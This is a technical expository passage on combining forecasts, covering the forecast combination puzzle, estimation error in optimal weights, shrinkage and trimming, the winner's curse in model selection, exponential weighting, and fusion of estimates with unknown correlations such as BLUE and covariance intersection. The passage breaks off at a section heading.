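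They tested the argument on forecasts of real US output from the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2019. They formed every group of three forecasters who had answered in more than 40 of the same quarters, which gave 6,648 triplets. On the data used to estimate them, the weights necessarily did at least as well as the equal-weight average. Out of sample, the average was better in about half of the triplets.

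That result is closer to a draw than to a win for equal weights. The triplets share members and quarters, so they amount to far fewer than 6,648 independent tests. But with three forecasters and 40 quarters, the threshold is only 5%, much lower than for a large panel, and estimating the weights still brought no dependable gain.

The survey also suggests why the gains are small. Elliott had already found that its forecasters had similar error variances and highly correlated errors. Some of that correlation comes from unforeseeable shocks, so Elliott and Liao measured the errors around an estimate of the forecastable part of each quarter's growth. Every pair of forecasters still had positively correlated errors.

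Elliott and Liao then drew correlation matrices at random, keeping the variances equal and ruling out negative correlations and negative optimal weights. Most gains from optimal weights were below 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 observations, nearly all the gains were smaller than the 6% loss from estimating the weights. With 200 observations, about 90% were still smaller than the loss at that sample size.

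Elliott and Liao also looked for the case in which simple averaging does worst under these restrictions. Suppose two of seven forecasters have uncorrelated errors. The other five make nearly identical forecasts, and their error is the average of the first two errors plus some noise of their own. The five add only that noise, yet a simple average gives them five sevenths of the weight. The optimal combination drops them and averages the other two. Elliott and Liao prove that in the worst case, the optimal weights are always equal on some forecasts and zero on the rest.

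These results depend heavily on restricting the weights to be non-negative. Without that restriction, estimated weights beat the average in many of the simulated cases. Unequal accuracy among the forecasts also favors estimated weights, but the assumption of equal variances excludes it. The survey supports that assumption for professional forecasters of output, but not for every collection of models.

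Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) argue in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that estimation error only partly explains why equal weights often win, because combinations can have different aims. "Combining for adaptation" aims to match the best individual forecast without knowing which one it is, while "combining for improvement" aims to beat all of them. A method designed for one aim can lose to the simple average when the data suit the other. Their procedure includes the simple average as a candidate forecast, so it can fall back on equal weights when nothing else does better.

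### When the best weights change

The condition above assumes that the error covariances stay constant, an assumption that favours regression, as Elliott and Liao point out. If the best weights change, a regression on the whole history estimates their average, which may not suit the next forecast.

Using only recent data makes the estimated weights more relevant but less precise. With ten forecasts, estimating the weights adds 22.5% to the optimal error variance when the history is 40 quarters, and 45% when it is 20. Weights that follow recent performance closely have the same problem, which fits Stock and Watson's finding that the least responsive combinations did best.

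Feedback also arrives late. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) notes that the loss on a forecast made H periods ahead can be observed only H periods later. Weights for one-year-ahead forecasts must therefore be estimated from forecasts that are at least a year old.

Changing weights are hard to distinguish from badly estimated ones. In the airline data, the regression weight on exponential smoothing was 1.26 in the first half of 1953 and 0.22 in the second. The standard errors are roughly 0.6 and 0.2, so chance could account for even a drop this large. Instability doesn't make equal weights optimal at any particular time, but equal weights don't rely on past estimates, which can go out of date when the models' relative accuracy changes.

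### Weak tests and estimation in two stages

Some of the evidence for the puzzle comes from comparisons that were too short to show which forecast was better. Chan and Pauwels simulated a series and compared the simple average of two poor forecasts with the forecast from the true model. Over test periods of five observations, the average had the lower mean squared error in more than 40% of the runs, but fewer than 4% of the runs showed a statistically significant difference. The average had the lower error less often as the test periods got longer.

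Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, show that the usual significance tests have low power to detect the benefit of better weights. The error variance is a parabola in the weight, almost flat near its minimum. Halving the distance from the optimal weight cuts the excess variance to a quarter, so moderate differences in weights produce only tiny differences in accuracy. The smallest gap in weights that a standard test can detect shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so detecting a gap half as large takes sixteen times as much data.

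In one of their simulations, the best weight was 0.25. At every sample size below 1,000, the standard test failed in more than half of the runs to detect that a weight of 0.5 was less accurate. They propose a corrected test that accounts for the fact that both the models and the weights are estimated. In a harder case, with 5,000 observations and a true best weight close to 0.5, the corrected test detected the difference in 65% of runs and the standard test in 1%.

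Weak tests explain why researchers so rarely find that estimated weights are significantly better, but not why the simple average would be more accurate, since noise in a comparison can favour either method. Estimation error is still needed to explain that.

Frazier and colleagues attribute the puzzle to estimation in two stages. Forecasters usually fit each model separately, then hold the models fixed while they estimate the weights. They could instead estimate the model parameters and weights together, choosing the values that make the combination as accurate as possible. A model may then forecast worse alone but complement the others better.

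Their example combines two models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index that allow volatility to change over time. They fitted the models to 3,783 trading days from 1990 to 2004 and tested them on 3,772 days from 2005 to 2019. The average log density (higher is better) was 3.348 with equal weights, 3.346 with weights estimated in two stages and 3.360 with one-step estimation. They call these training scores, but optimal weights can't score below equal weights on the data used to fit them, so these are presumably test scores. The one-step combination was significantly better than the other two, which did not differ significantly.

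One-step estimation requires access to the models, so it isn't possible with survey answers or with forecasts from another institution. The proof that it performs better also assumes a sample that grows without limit. Fifteen years of daily returns come close to meeting that assumption, but 40 quarters of inflation data do not, and estimating all the parameters jointly on such a small sample could increase the estimation error.

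*The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network on simulated series, each a mixture of exponential smoothing and a Box–Jenkins process with a random weight. Since the true weight is known in the simulations, the network can learn to estimate both the weight and the best forecast directly from a series, without fitting the component models. How well this works on real data depends on how closely the data resemble the simulated mixtures.

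### Ignoring correlations, shrinking and trimming

Most remedies depart somewhat from the optimal weights to reduce estimation error. The simplest, which Smith and Wallis support, is to ignore the correlations and make each weight inversely proportional to the model's mean squared error. In simulations by Claeskens and colleagues, these weights kept most of the gain when one forecast was much better and lost at most about 1% when the two were equally good. For the airline forecasts, this method gives exponential smoothing a weight of 0.64 and produces a mean squared error of 119 in the second half of the year, which is worse than the simple average's 94 but much better than the 349 from regression weights.

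The drawback of equal weights is that near-duplicate models get too much weight. In the earlier example of two near-duplicates and a third, equally accurate model, the third would get a weight of one third instead of nearly half.

Shrinkage uses the correlations but trusts the estimates only partly. It replaces the estimated weights by

λŵ + (1 − λ)/m

where λ lies between 0 (equal weights) and 1 (no shrinkage). Let G be the excess error variance of the simple average over the optimum and C the cost of estimating the weights. If the estimated weights are right on average and independent of the current forecasts, the shrunk weights have an expected excess of

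λ²C + (1 − λ)²G

This is smallest at λ = G/(G + C), where it equals GC/(G + C). This minimum is below both G and C, so the right amount of shrinkage beats both the simple average and the unshrunk weights.

But the improvement may be small. With ten forecasts and 40 quarters, C is 22.5% of the optimal error variance. If G is 5%, the best λ is 0.18, and the excess falls only from 5% to 4.1%. The forecaster doesn't know G either, and a poor guess at λ can eliminate this gain.

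Trimming means dropping some forecasts and averaging the rest. One method drops the forecasts with the worst records. Another searches for the group whose average would have done best in the past. Elliott and Liao propose the second method because averaging such a group is the best choice in the worst case for simple averaging. They compared it with the alternatives in simulations with seven forecasts and 100 past observations. The figures below are mean squared errors, and both the unforeseeable shock and each forecaster's own noise have a variance of 1.

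| Error structure | True optimal weights | Regression weights | Shrunk weights | Best past group | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum averages 2 of 7 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.53 | 1.72 |
| Optimum averages 6 of 7 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Random, optimal weights not negative | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.43 |
| Random, negative weights allowed | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

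Searching for a group of forecasts works very well when most of them are redundant, but does more harm than good when only one of the seven is. The search is a form of estimation, because seven forecasts can form 127 possible groups and the one with the best record may have been lucky. The shrunk weights stayed close to the simple average in every row.

The partially egalitarian lasso, which Diebold and Shin introduced in 2019, combines trimming with shrinkage. A lasso is a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets some of them to exactly zero. Their version uses this penalty to discard some forecasts, then pulls the weights of the remaining forecasts towards equality. When Diebold and Shin chose the strength of the penalties in hindsight, the best solution discarded most of the forecasters and averaged the rest. Elliott and Liao later derived the same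 form for the worst case of simple averaging.

### Correcting the combined forecast

Liu and Vasnev correct the combined forecast's errors instead of changing the weights. If the combined forecast was too low last time, it is often too low again, so they add a fraction of the last error to the next forecast. They find that a fraction of about 0.5 is a good starting point.

In March 1953 the average of the two airline forecasts was 21 too low. Adding half of that error to the April forecast reduces April's error from 20 to 9.5. The correction can also make a forecast worse, as in May, when it changes the error from −3 to −13. Over the whole year, it lowers the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger reduction than combining the forecasts achieved.

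Liu and Vasnev also tested the correction on unemployment forecasts from six members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, evaluated from 2006 to 2019. Before correction, the mean squared error was 0.156 for the simple average and 0.161 for the estimated optimal weights. Adding half of the last error lowered these to 0.080 and 0.092. The corrected optimal weights thus beat the uncorrected average, which Liu and Vasnev count as partly resolving the puzzle. But the like-for-like comparison is with the corrected average, which was still more accurate. Estimating the weights and the correction together gave 0.083, close to the corrected average's 0.080.

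These gains assume that the forecaster already knows the last error, but in the survey, the outcome for the current quarter hasn't been published when forecasters predict the next one. When Liu and Vasnev used only published outcomes for the whole panel, leaving out the COVID period, even the best fixed fraction lowered the root mean squared error for unemployment by 1%. It brought essentially no improvement for output, industrial production and inflation. Replacing the missing outcome with the survey's estimate for the current quarter raised the gain for unemployment to 5%, but did little for the other three.

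## What goes wrong when one model is chosen

Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) point out in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* that choosing a single model is also a weighted average, with a weight of one on the chosen model and zero on the others. The forecaster still has to estimate these weights by using past errors to decide which model to choose, and a wrong choice gives all the weight to a worse model.

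Anyone choosing between the 1953 airline forecasts on their record at the end of June would have picked exponential smoothing over Box–Jenkins. In the second half of the year, the mean squared error of exponential smoothing was more than twice that of Box–Jenkins or the simple average.

### The winner's curse

Suppose ten models are equally good, with normally distributed errors that have a variance of 1 and are independent across models and periods. A forecaster picks the model with the lowest mean squared error over 20 past periods.

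Each model's past mean squared error has an expected value of 1 and a standard deviation of √(2/20), or 0.32. The lowest of the ten is 0.57 on average. Because the models are equally good, this lead is luck, and the model with the lowest past error still has an expected squared error of 1 in the next period. The simple average of all ten forecasts has an expected squared error of 0.1.

The model with the best record has usually been lucky as well as good, so its record overstates its accuracy. This is called the winner's curse. The table shows the selected model's average past mean squared error when every candidate's true mean squared error is 1.

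| Candidates | 20 past periods | 100 past periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

Choosing the model with the best record overstates its accuracy, especially when the record is short or there are many candidates. With 100 candidates and 100 observations, the chosen model still looks about a third better than it is.

If the ten models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the winner's past error is about 0.79, because the shared errors affect every model's record alike and the records differ less by luck. Its future error is still 1. But the simple average has an error of 0.91, so picking one model instead of averaging adds much less error than it did when the errors were independent.

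Mannes and colleagues describe a case from the *Wall Street Journal*, which in January 2006 published forecasts from roughly 50 economists and reported that Sung Won Sohn had been the most accurate over the previous six months. Over the next six months, his forecasts ranked 34th for GDP growth and 32nd for inflation. One case can't show how often this happens, but we would expect a fall from first place to the lower half if most of his lead had been luck.

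People tend to look for the best forecaster, partly because they underestimate how much averaging reduces error. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about five people who forecast attendance at film screenings, with typical errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. When asked what error to expect from averaging the five forecasts, 67 of the adults answered 30, which would be right only if all five forecasters always missed in the same direction.

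### Choosing methods in the M3 competition

Michèle Hibon and Theodoros Evgeniou report in *To combine or not to combine* that the best single methods in the M3 competition were, in hindsight, as accurate as the best combinations. They also proposed and applied a simple criterion for selecting a single method or a combination without knowing the test results. The combinations selected this way were significantly more accurate than the single methods, and their accuracy varied less. They conclude that the advantage of combining is lower risk.

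The comparison involves selection on both sides, since picking from a list of combinations also rewards luck, but a bad pick among combinations does less damage. In the example with ten independent models, there are 45 possible pairs, and the pair with the best record will also have been lucky. But every pair has a future error variance of 0.5, half that of a single model, so the forecaster gets the same reduction whichever pair is chosen.

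Makridakis and Winkler had similarly found in *Averages of Forecasts* (1983) that accuracy improved and varied less between combinations as they averaged more methods. The choice of methods therefore matters less when more are included.

### When choosing one model is right

Selection works well when one model is clearly better, the ranking is stable and the record is long enough to reveal it. Error correlation matters too. Take two models whose errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, and suppose a forecaster picks the one with the lower mean squared error over 20 past periods. With normal errors that are independent over time, the results are:

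| ρ | Chance of picking the better model | Expected squared error of selected model | Expected squared error of simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 96% | 1.02 | 1.15 |

High correlation favours selection because it reduces the gain from averaging and makes the better model easier to identify. Errors that both models share largely cancel out when we compare their records. At ρ = 0, a record of 100 periods would raise the chance of picking the better model from 79% to about 97%. The simple average would still be far more accurate than the chosen model, since even the better model has an error variance of 1.

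Yang (2003), in *Regression with multiple candidate models*, used simulated linear regressions to compare a method for mixing models with selecting one by AIC or BIC, two common criteria that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. Selection did well when the noise was weak, but mixing gained the advantage as the noise grew.

Forecasters don't know beforehand which situation they are in, but they can check how fragile their choice of model is. In *Combining linear regression models* (2005), Yuan and Yang propose a measure called perturbation instability in estimation (PIE). To calculate it, forecasters disturb the data slightly, repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of model, and measure how much the estimates change. If a small disturbance leads to a different model and very different estimates, the original choice depended on noise. Yuan and Yang show that selection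 can have a high PIE and that combining the models then makes the estimates much more stable, so they recommend combining when selection is unstable.

A model can be a stable choice, winning in every perturbed version of the old data, and still fail on new data if the economy changes.

The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, addresses a related question: can the data identify a best model at all? It works by elimination:

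1. Start with all the models and test the hypothesis that they have equal expected losses.
2. If the test rejects the hypothesis, remove the model with the worst performance relative to the others.
3. Repeat the test on the remaining models, and stop when it no longer rejects.

The surviving models form the set. At a 90% confidence level, the set includes the best model with a probability of at least 90% in large samples. If only one model survives, the record supports calling it the best. If eight out of ten survive, picking the one with the lowest past error relies on a difference that could be due to chance.

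The set can be large because the models are equally good or because there is too little data to separate them. Tests of forecast accuracy often have low power, so remaining in the set is weak evidence that a model is good. Even if only one model remains, it may be worse than a combination. In the table above, enough data would eliminate the weaker model at ρ = 0, even though averaging it with the better one cuts the error variance by 39%.

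### How much selection can cost in the worst case

Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008), in *Learning by mirror averaging*, compare rules that must pick one candidate with rules that may mix them. They measure the excess risk, which is a rule's expected loss minus that of the best single candidate. For M candidates and n past observations under squared loss:

- The best mixing rules have an excess risk of at most order (log M)/n.
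- Any rule that must pick one candidate has an excess risk of at least order √((log M)/n) in the worst case.

With ten candidates and 100 observations, these expressions are 0.023 for mixing and 0.15 for selection. Both are multiplied by unknown constants, so the figures only show how quickly each bound shrinks. Halving the bound takes twice as much data for mixing and four times as much for selection.

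In the worst case for selection, one of the M candidates is better than the others by about √((log M)/n), which is just too small an advantage to detect reliably. Any selection rule will therefore sometimes pick a worse candidate, whose error is larger by that amount. The ambiguity decomposition explains why a mixture has some protection. Mixing removes more error the further apart the forecasts are, and when they are close together, choosing the wrong one adds little error.

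This worst case doesn't arise when one candidate is much better than the others, because selection then finds it quickly. The result also assumes that the observations are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, and that the candidates were fitted beforehand on separate data. Few economic series meet these conditions.

Mixing at this rate adds much less estimation error than estimating optimal weights, because it aims only to match the best candidate. Going from 10 to 100 forecasts doubles log M but multiplies the number of free weights in a regression by eleven.

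### Exponential weighting

One way to mix is to shift weight gradually away from models with large losses. A forecaster who uses exponential weighting goes through these steps:

1. Give all M models a weight of 1/M.
2. Forecast with the weighted average.
3. When the outcome arrives, calculate each model's loss ℓ, such as its squared error.
4. Multiply each model's weight by exp(−ηℓ), so that larger losses reduce it more.
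5. Divide all the weights by their total so that they sum to one again, and return to step 2.

Each model's weight is proportional to exp(−ηL), where L is the model's total loss to date and the learning rate η sets how fast the weights respond to losses. At η = 0 the weights stay equal, and as η grows the rule approaches picking the model with the lowest total loss. With the log score as the loss and η = 1, these are the weights of Bayesian model averaging.

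We can apply this to the three invented models X, Y and Z from the first section, whose errors never exceed 4. We set the learning rate to 1/32, for the reason given in the proof below.

| Period | Weight on X | Weight on Y | Weight on Z | Combined error | Error of simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | +1.00 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 | −1.85 | −2 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.36 | +0.70 | +1 |
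| 4 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.34 | +1.83 | +2 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.42 | −1.46 | −2 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.44 | −1.08 | 0 |

Over the six periods, the squared errors total 11.6 for exponential weighting, 14 for the simple average and 15 for Z, the best model in hindsight. A forecaster who picked the leader after each period would have used Y from period 2 onwards, with a total of 28 over periods 2 to 6, compared with 10.6 for exponential weighting.

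The regret is the combination's total loss minus that of the best model in hindsight. If no error exceeds some size B, the regret has an upper limit that holds for every possible sequence of outcomes.

To derive it, let S be the average over the M models of exp(−ηL). S starts at 1. In each period it gets multiplied by the weighted average of exp(−ηℓ), using that period's weights. For squared error, exp(−ηℓ) is a concave function of the forecast as long as η is at most 1/(2B²), which is 1/32 when B = 4. A concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function. Each period's multiplier is therefore at most exp(−η × the combination's loss), and after all the periods

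S ≤ exp(−η × the combination's total loss)

S is also an average of M positive terms, one of which belongs to the best model, so

S ≥ (1/M) exp(−η × the best model's total loss)

Putting the two together, taking logarithms and setting η = 1/(2B²) gives

combination's total loss ≤ best model's total loss + 2B² log M

The last term doesn't depend on the number of periods, so the average regret per period falls towards zero or below. Juditsky and colleagues use similar steps for random data, but their final combination averages the weights from all periods.

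The bound can be very loose. In the example it limits the total loss to 15 + 32 log 3, or about 50, but the actual total was 11.6. It guarantees a result close to the best single model's, which can still be poor if all the models are poor. It doesn't guarantee that exponential weighting will beat the simple average or come close to the optimal weights.

Exponential weighting can in effect select a single model. Suppose again that two models have uncorrelated errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2. The weaker model's squared error is larger by 0.44 per period on average. With η = 1/32, its weight after 500 periods will typically be about 0.001, so the combination has almost the same error variance as the better model alone (1.00). Equal weights would give 0.61. The bound still holds because it only compares the combination with the better model.

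The comparison is also with one fixed model over the whole period. If a model with a poor record suddenly becomes the best, its weight starts out tiny and may take a long time to recover. Faster learning or discounting old losses can help, but the weights then depend on fewer observations.

### Averaging a chosen few

A forecaster can also average the few models with the smallest past errors, instead of choosing one or using all of them. In the example with ten equally good, independent models, averaging any three reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.33. Averaging all ten reduces it to 0.1, so three models achieve about three quarters of the full reduction. If the models differ in quality, averaging only the top few also excludes some of the worst, and the forecaster needn't identify the best one exactly.

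Mannes and colleagues compared choosing the top-ranked person with averaging several people's answers, using nearly 31,700 numerical estimates from laboratory studies and about 28,000 forecasts of US economic indicators between 1969 and 2009. They ranked people by past accuracy, giving recent quarters more weight in the economic data. Averages of the top three to six people consistently beat the top-ranked person and did at least as well as the average of the whole panel.

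The published paper, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), develops the same idea. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes a test on the Survey of Professional Forecasters that ranked economists by their accuracy over the previous five quarters. The average of the top ten was more accurate than the average of the full panel, and adding more forecasters to the ten made it less accurate. When economists were chosen at random, larger groups were always more accurate. The past rankings must therefore have contained some information about future accuracy, though they are a poor guide to who will come first.

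The forecaster still has to decide how many forecasts to include. Mannes and colleagues acknowledge that the best number is hard to know in advance, so they tested fixed rules such as "choose 3".

In *Another look at forecast selection and combination*, Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2018) examined the same choice for statistical models. They fitted 30 versions of exponential smoothing, with different trends and seasonal patterns, to 2,426 series from the M3 competition, inventory statistics, a household goods manufacturer and a supermarket chain.

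They ranked and weighted the models in two ways. The first used the AICc, a version of the AIC for small samples, with weights that fall exponentially as a model's score gets worse, much as in exponential weighting. The second used mean squared errors on 36 validation periods before the test, with weights inversely proportional to those errors. The table shows mean absolute errors across all the series, divided by the error from picking one model by AICc, so values below 1 mean a smaller error than that choice.

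| Models used | Equal weights | AICc weights | Validation weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one | – | 1.000 | 1.006 |
| Best quarter | – | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Best half | – | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| All 30 | 1.040 | 0.987 | 0.991 |

The equal-weight average of all 30 models was 4% worse than selecting a single model. Many of the models had the wrong form for the series, such as a seasonal pattern where none existed, and the average gave them as much weight as the suitable ones.

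When the weights reflected past performance, combining beat selection, but only by 1–2%. Dropping the weaker models made almost no difference with AICc weights, which were already close to zero for poor models. It helped more with validation weights, which fall more slowly as models get worse. On the M3 series, however, validation weights worked best with all 30 models, giving a relative error of 0.955, compared with 0.966 for the best quarter of them.

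Kourentzes and colleagues also propose choosing the cut-off automatically, by sorting the models from best to worst and adding them until the score suddenly gets much worse. They detect that jump with the rule used to identify outliers in a box plot. With validation scores and weights, this method gave a relative error of 0.987, slightly worse than the fixed cut-offs of a quarter and a half. Trimming by searching for the group with the best past performance did worse, at 1.017. Thirty models can form about a billion groups, and even in the random sample that was searched, a group could easily score best by chance.

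A ranking by individual accuracy also ignores how much the forecasts overlap. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* measures each person's contribution relative to the group and gives weight only to those whose contribution is positive. With 1,233 forecasters and almost 200 current events, this method was more accurate than weighting people equally or by individual accuracy.

The model confidence set can also provide the shortlist. *Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025) used it to decide which models to average when estimating Singapore's current GDP growth before the official figures came out. Combining the strong models reduced the errors further.

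These comparisons are fair only if the ranking comes from earlier data. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports that averages of the top teams' forecasts consistently beat the best team, and that averaging the forecasts of about half the teams was still roughly as accurate as the best team. But it appears to have ranked the teams by their scores in the competition itself, which nobody could have known beforehand. The result therefore shows how much averaging can add to good forecasts, but not that past scores would have identified those forecasts.

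## Merging estimates that come with stated uncertainties

The methods described so far calculate weights from past errors, but physicists, navigation engineers and aircraft designers often have no record of them. Instead, each instrument or model gives a value and a standard deviation, and the rule for merging these estimates has to produce both. Engineers call this kind of merging data fusion or information fusion.

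Suppose source A reports 10 ± 2 and source B reports 13 ± 3 for the same quantity, where ± gives one standard deviation. How to merge them depends on the correlation ρ between their errors, which neither report contains.

### Inverse-variance weighting

If the errors are independent, each estimate gets a weight proportional to one divided by its variance. This inverse is called the precision, and the precisions of independent estimates add up to the precision of the merged estimate:

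1/V = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

A has a precision of 1/4 and B has 1/9, so the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. The merged estimate is 10.9 ± 1.7.

V depends only on the stated variances, so the merged uncertainty is the same however far apart the two values are. Reports of 10 ± 2 and 30 ± 3 would also give a merged standard deviation of 1.7, although at least one source would almost certainly have misjudged its uncertainty.

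### Using a known correlation

Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a rule for combining estimates from experts or models whose errors are dependent. The rule assumes that the errors are jointly normal and that the person combining the estimates has no prior opinion. The combined distribution is then normal, and its mean and variance come from the same formulas as the optimal weights, with stated variances in place of variances estimated from past errors. Winkler found the result "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence".

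Particle physicists call the same rule the best linear unbiased estimate. *BLUE* (2020), which describes software for it, explains that "best" means the result has the smallest variance, "linear" that it is a weighted sum of the estimates, and "unbiased" that its average over many repetitions would equal the true value. In 1986 Bar-Shalom and Campo published a version for tracking. Two radar stations' estimates of an aircraft's position can have correlated errors even if their instruments are independent, because both estimates assume the same model of the aircraft's motion and an unexpected turn causes errors in both.

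The table applies the formula to sources A and B.

| ρ | Weight on A (10 ± 2) | Weight on B (13 ± 3) | Merged estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 10.9 ± 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 10.4 ± 2.0 |
| 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10.0 ± 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | −0.64 | 8.1 ± 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 2.73 | −1.73 | 4.8 ± 0.8 |
| 1 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 4.0 ± 0.0 |

The merged uncertainty is largest at ρ = 2/3, the ratio of the two standard deviations, where B gets no weight. Above that value, the merged estimate lies below both inputs and its stated uncertainty shrinks as ρ rises.

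### Answers outside both estimates

In *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, Valassi and Chierici (2013) explain what changes at this threshold by splitting the errors into parts. At ρ = 0.5, the covariance of the two errors is 3. We can treat each error as a shared part with variance 3 plus an independent part with variance 1 for A and 6 for B. Merging the independent parts by inverse-variance weighting leaves a variance of 0.86. Adding the shared part back gives a total variance of 3.86, or an uncertainty of ± 2.0. B helps because it contributes some independent information.

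At ρ = 0.9 the covariance is 5.4, which is more than A's variance of 4, so this split is impossible. Valassi and Chierici instead split the errors into a part that is identical in both sources and a disturbance that affects both to different degrees. Here, a disturbance of one standard deviation moves A by 0.94 and B by 2.43. The gap between the estimates comes entirely from the disturbance, so B helps correct A even though B is less precise. A gap of 3 means the disturbance was about two standard deviations and pushed A up by 1.9. Subtracting this from 10 gives 8.1.

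*Combining parameter values or p-values* (2017) calls this kind of extrapolation "entirely sensible" but warns that the result is sensitive to the stated uncertainties and correlations. If a physicist assumes ρ = 0.9 when the true value is 0.5, the merged estimate of 8.1 has a stated standard deviation of 1.8 but an actual one of 2.8, so A alone would have been more accurate. Even if the true correlation were 0.8, the actual standard deviation would be 2.1, still slightly larger than A's.

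The gap between the reports is a weak check on the assumed correlation. At ρ = 0.9, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 1.5, so a gap of 3 should be rare. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation would be 3.6 and a gap of 3 would be unsurprising. A larger gap makes the formula extrapolate further, but it is also evidence that the assumed correlation or the stated uncertainties are wrong.

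Physicists often assume, as a precaution, that systematic errors, which repeated measurement doesn't average out, are fully correlated between experiments. This assumption can understate the uncertainty. If the errors of A and B always stood in the ratio 2 to 3, for example, the only possible true value would be 4, with no uncertainty. Valassi and Chierici show that whenever a weight is negative, raising some correlation would lower the stated uncertainty. For two estimates, the cautious choice is therefore the plausible value of ρ closest to σ₁/σ₂. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) advises determining ρ accurately when a weight is negative, because otherwise the result may understate the uncertainty.

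A measurement with a negative weight can still reduce the uncertainty of the combined estimate. One example from Valassi and Chierici combines an independent measurement of 103 ± 3.87 with two others, 99 ± 4 and 101 ± 8, whose errors have a correlation of 0.875. The best combination is 100 ± 2.45, and it gives the measurement of 101 ± 8 a weight of −0.3. Without that measurement, the result would be 101.1 ± 2.8.

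Such high correlations can arise when several groups in one collaboration analyse nearly the same data. *Combining parameter values or p-values* suggests that combining their results may not be sensible in that case. Using only the better analysis loses little precision. At ρ = 0.9, A alone has a standard deviation of 2.0, compared with 1.8 for the best possible combination with B.

### Double counting

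Treating estimates as independent when they share data counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose two robots both take the estimate 10 ± 2 from the same map, and each merges the other's estimate with its own as if the errors were independent. Both now have 10 ± 1.4. Each further exchange halves the variance again, so after four rounds both have 10 ± 0.5. The actual standard deviation is still 2, because neither robot has observed anything new.

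*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists common situations where the correlation is unknown, including reused maps, decentralised networks and the merging of tracks from separate filters. The known-correlation formula would solve the problem if someone kept a record of which data went into each estimate, but such a record is difficult to keep in a large network where estimates pass through many nodes.

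### Covariance intersection

Julier and Uhlmann published a rule in 1997 that doesn't need the correlation. Each source reports a vector x of estimates, such as a position in two dimensions, and a covariance matrix P. Covariance intersection merges them by

P⁻¹ = ωP_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹

x = P[ωP_A⁻¹x_A + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹x_B]

where ω lies between 0 and 1. Users generally choose ω to make P small, for instance by minimising the sum of its variances. Under independence the two inverse matrices would simply be added, while covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them. If the robots used this rule, merging 10 ± 2 with itself would give 10 ± 2 every time.

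According to *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023), if neither source understates its error covariance, the rule guarantees that the merged covariance doesn't understate the merged error, whatever the correlation. *State Estimation* (2026) notes that this holds for any ω between 0 and 1.

The proof is short for a single number. Let e_A and e_B be the errors, and divide each by its stated variance to get a = e_A/σ_A² and b = e_B/σ_B². The merged error is P(ωa + (1 − ω)b). The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, so

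(ωa + (1 − ω)b)² ≤ ωa² + (1 − ω)b²

If the stated variances are correct, the expected values of a² and b² are 1/σ_A² and 1/σ_B². The right side then has an expected value of ω/σ_A² + (1 − ω)/σ_B², which is 1/P by definition. The expected squared error of the merged estimate is therefore at most P² × 1/P = P. The correlation affects only the product ab, which doesn't appear on the right side. For vectors, the same argument works in every direction.

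For a single number, covariance intersection just selects the estimate with the smaller stated variance. The merged precision is a weighted average of 1/4 and 1/9, so it is highest when all the weight is on 1/4. The result is 10 ± 2, and B is ignored. Setting ω to one half would also be safe, but it would give 10.9 ± 2.4, which has the same centre as the result under independence but twice its variance.

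The known-correlation formula also gives A's 10 ± 2 when ρ = 2/3, the correlation at which B is least useful. *State Estimation* criticises covariance intersection as pessimistic and says that it treats the data as totally correlated. More precisely, covariance intersection guards against the worst correlation, which here is 2/3, whereas total correlation would have given 4 ± 0.

In more than one dimension, the rule can give a smaller total variance than either source. Suppose one camera locates an object with variances of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, another has variances of 4 and 1, and each camera's east-west error is uncorrelated with its north-south error. With ω = 0.5, the merged precision in each direction is the average of 1 and 1/4, or 0.625, so both variances are 1.6. Their sum is 3.2, compared with 5 for each camera alone. If the cameras were independent, inverse-variance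 weighting would reduce both variances to 0.8.

Someone who needs only the two coordinates separately could take each from the camera that measures it better, giving each a variance of 1. But the errors in the two coordinates may be correlated, and in the worst case the sum of the coordinates has a variance of 4. Covariance intersection limits the variance of the sum to 3.2, because its guarantee covers every linear combination of the coordinates at once. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes this as accepting conservatism in exchange for consistency.

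According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016), covariance intersection doesn't correspond to maximum likelihood for any correlation, and its bound on the error can be very loose. The paper proposes an alternative that gives the maximum-likelihood estimate for some worst-case correlation.

### Partial knowledge of the correlation

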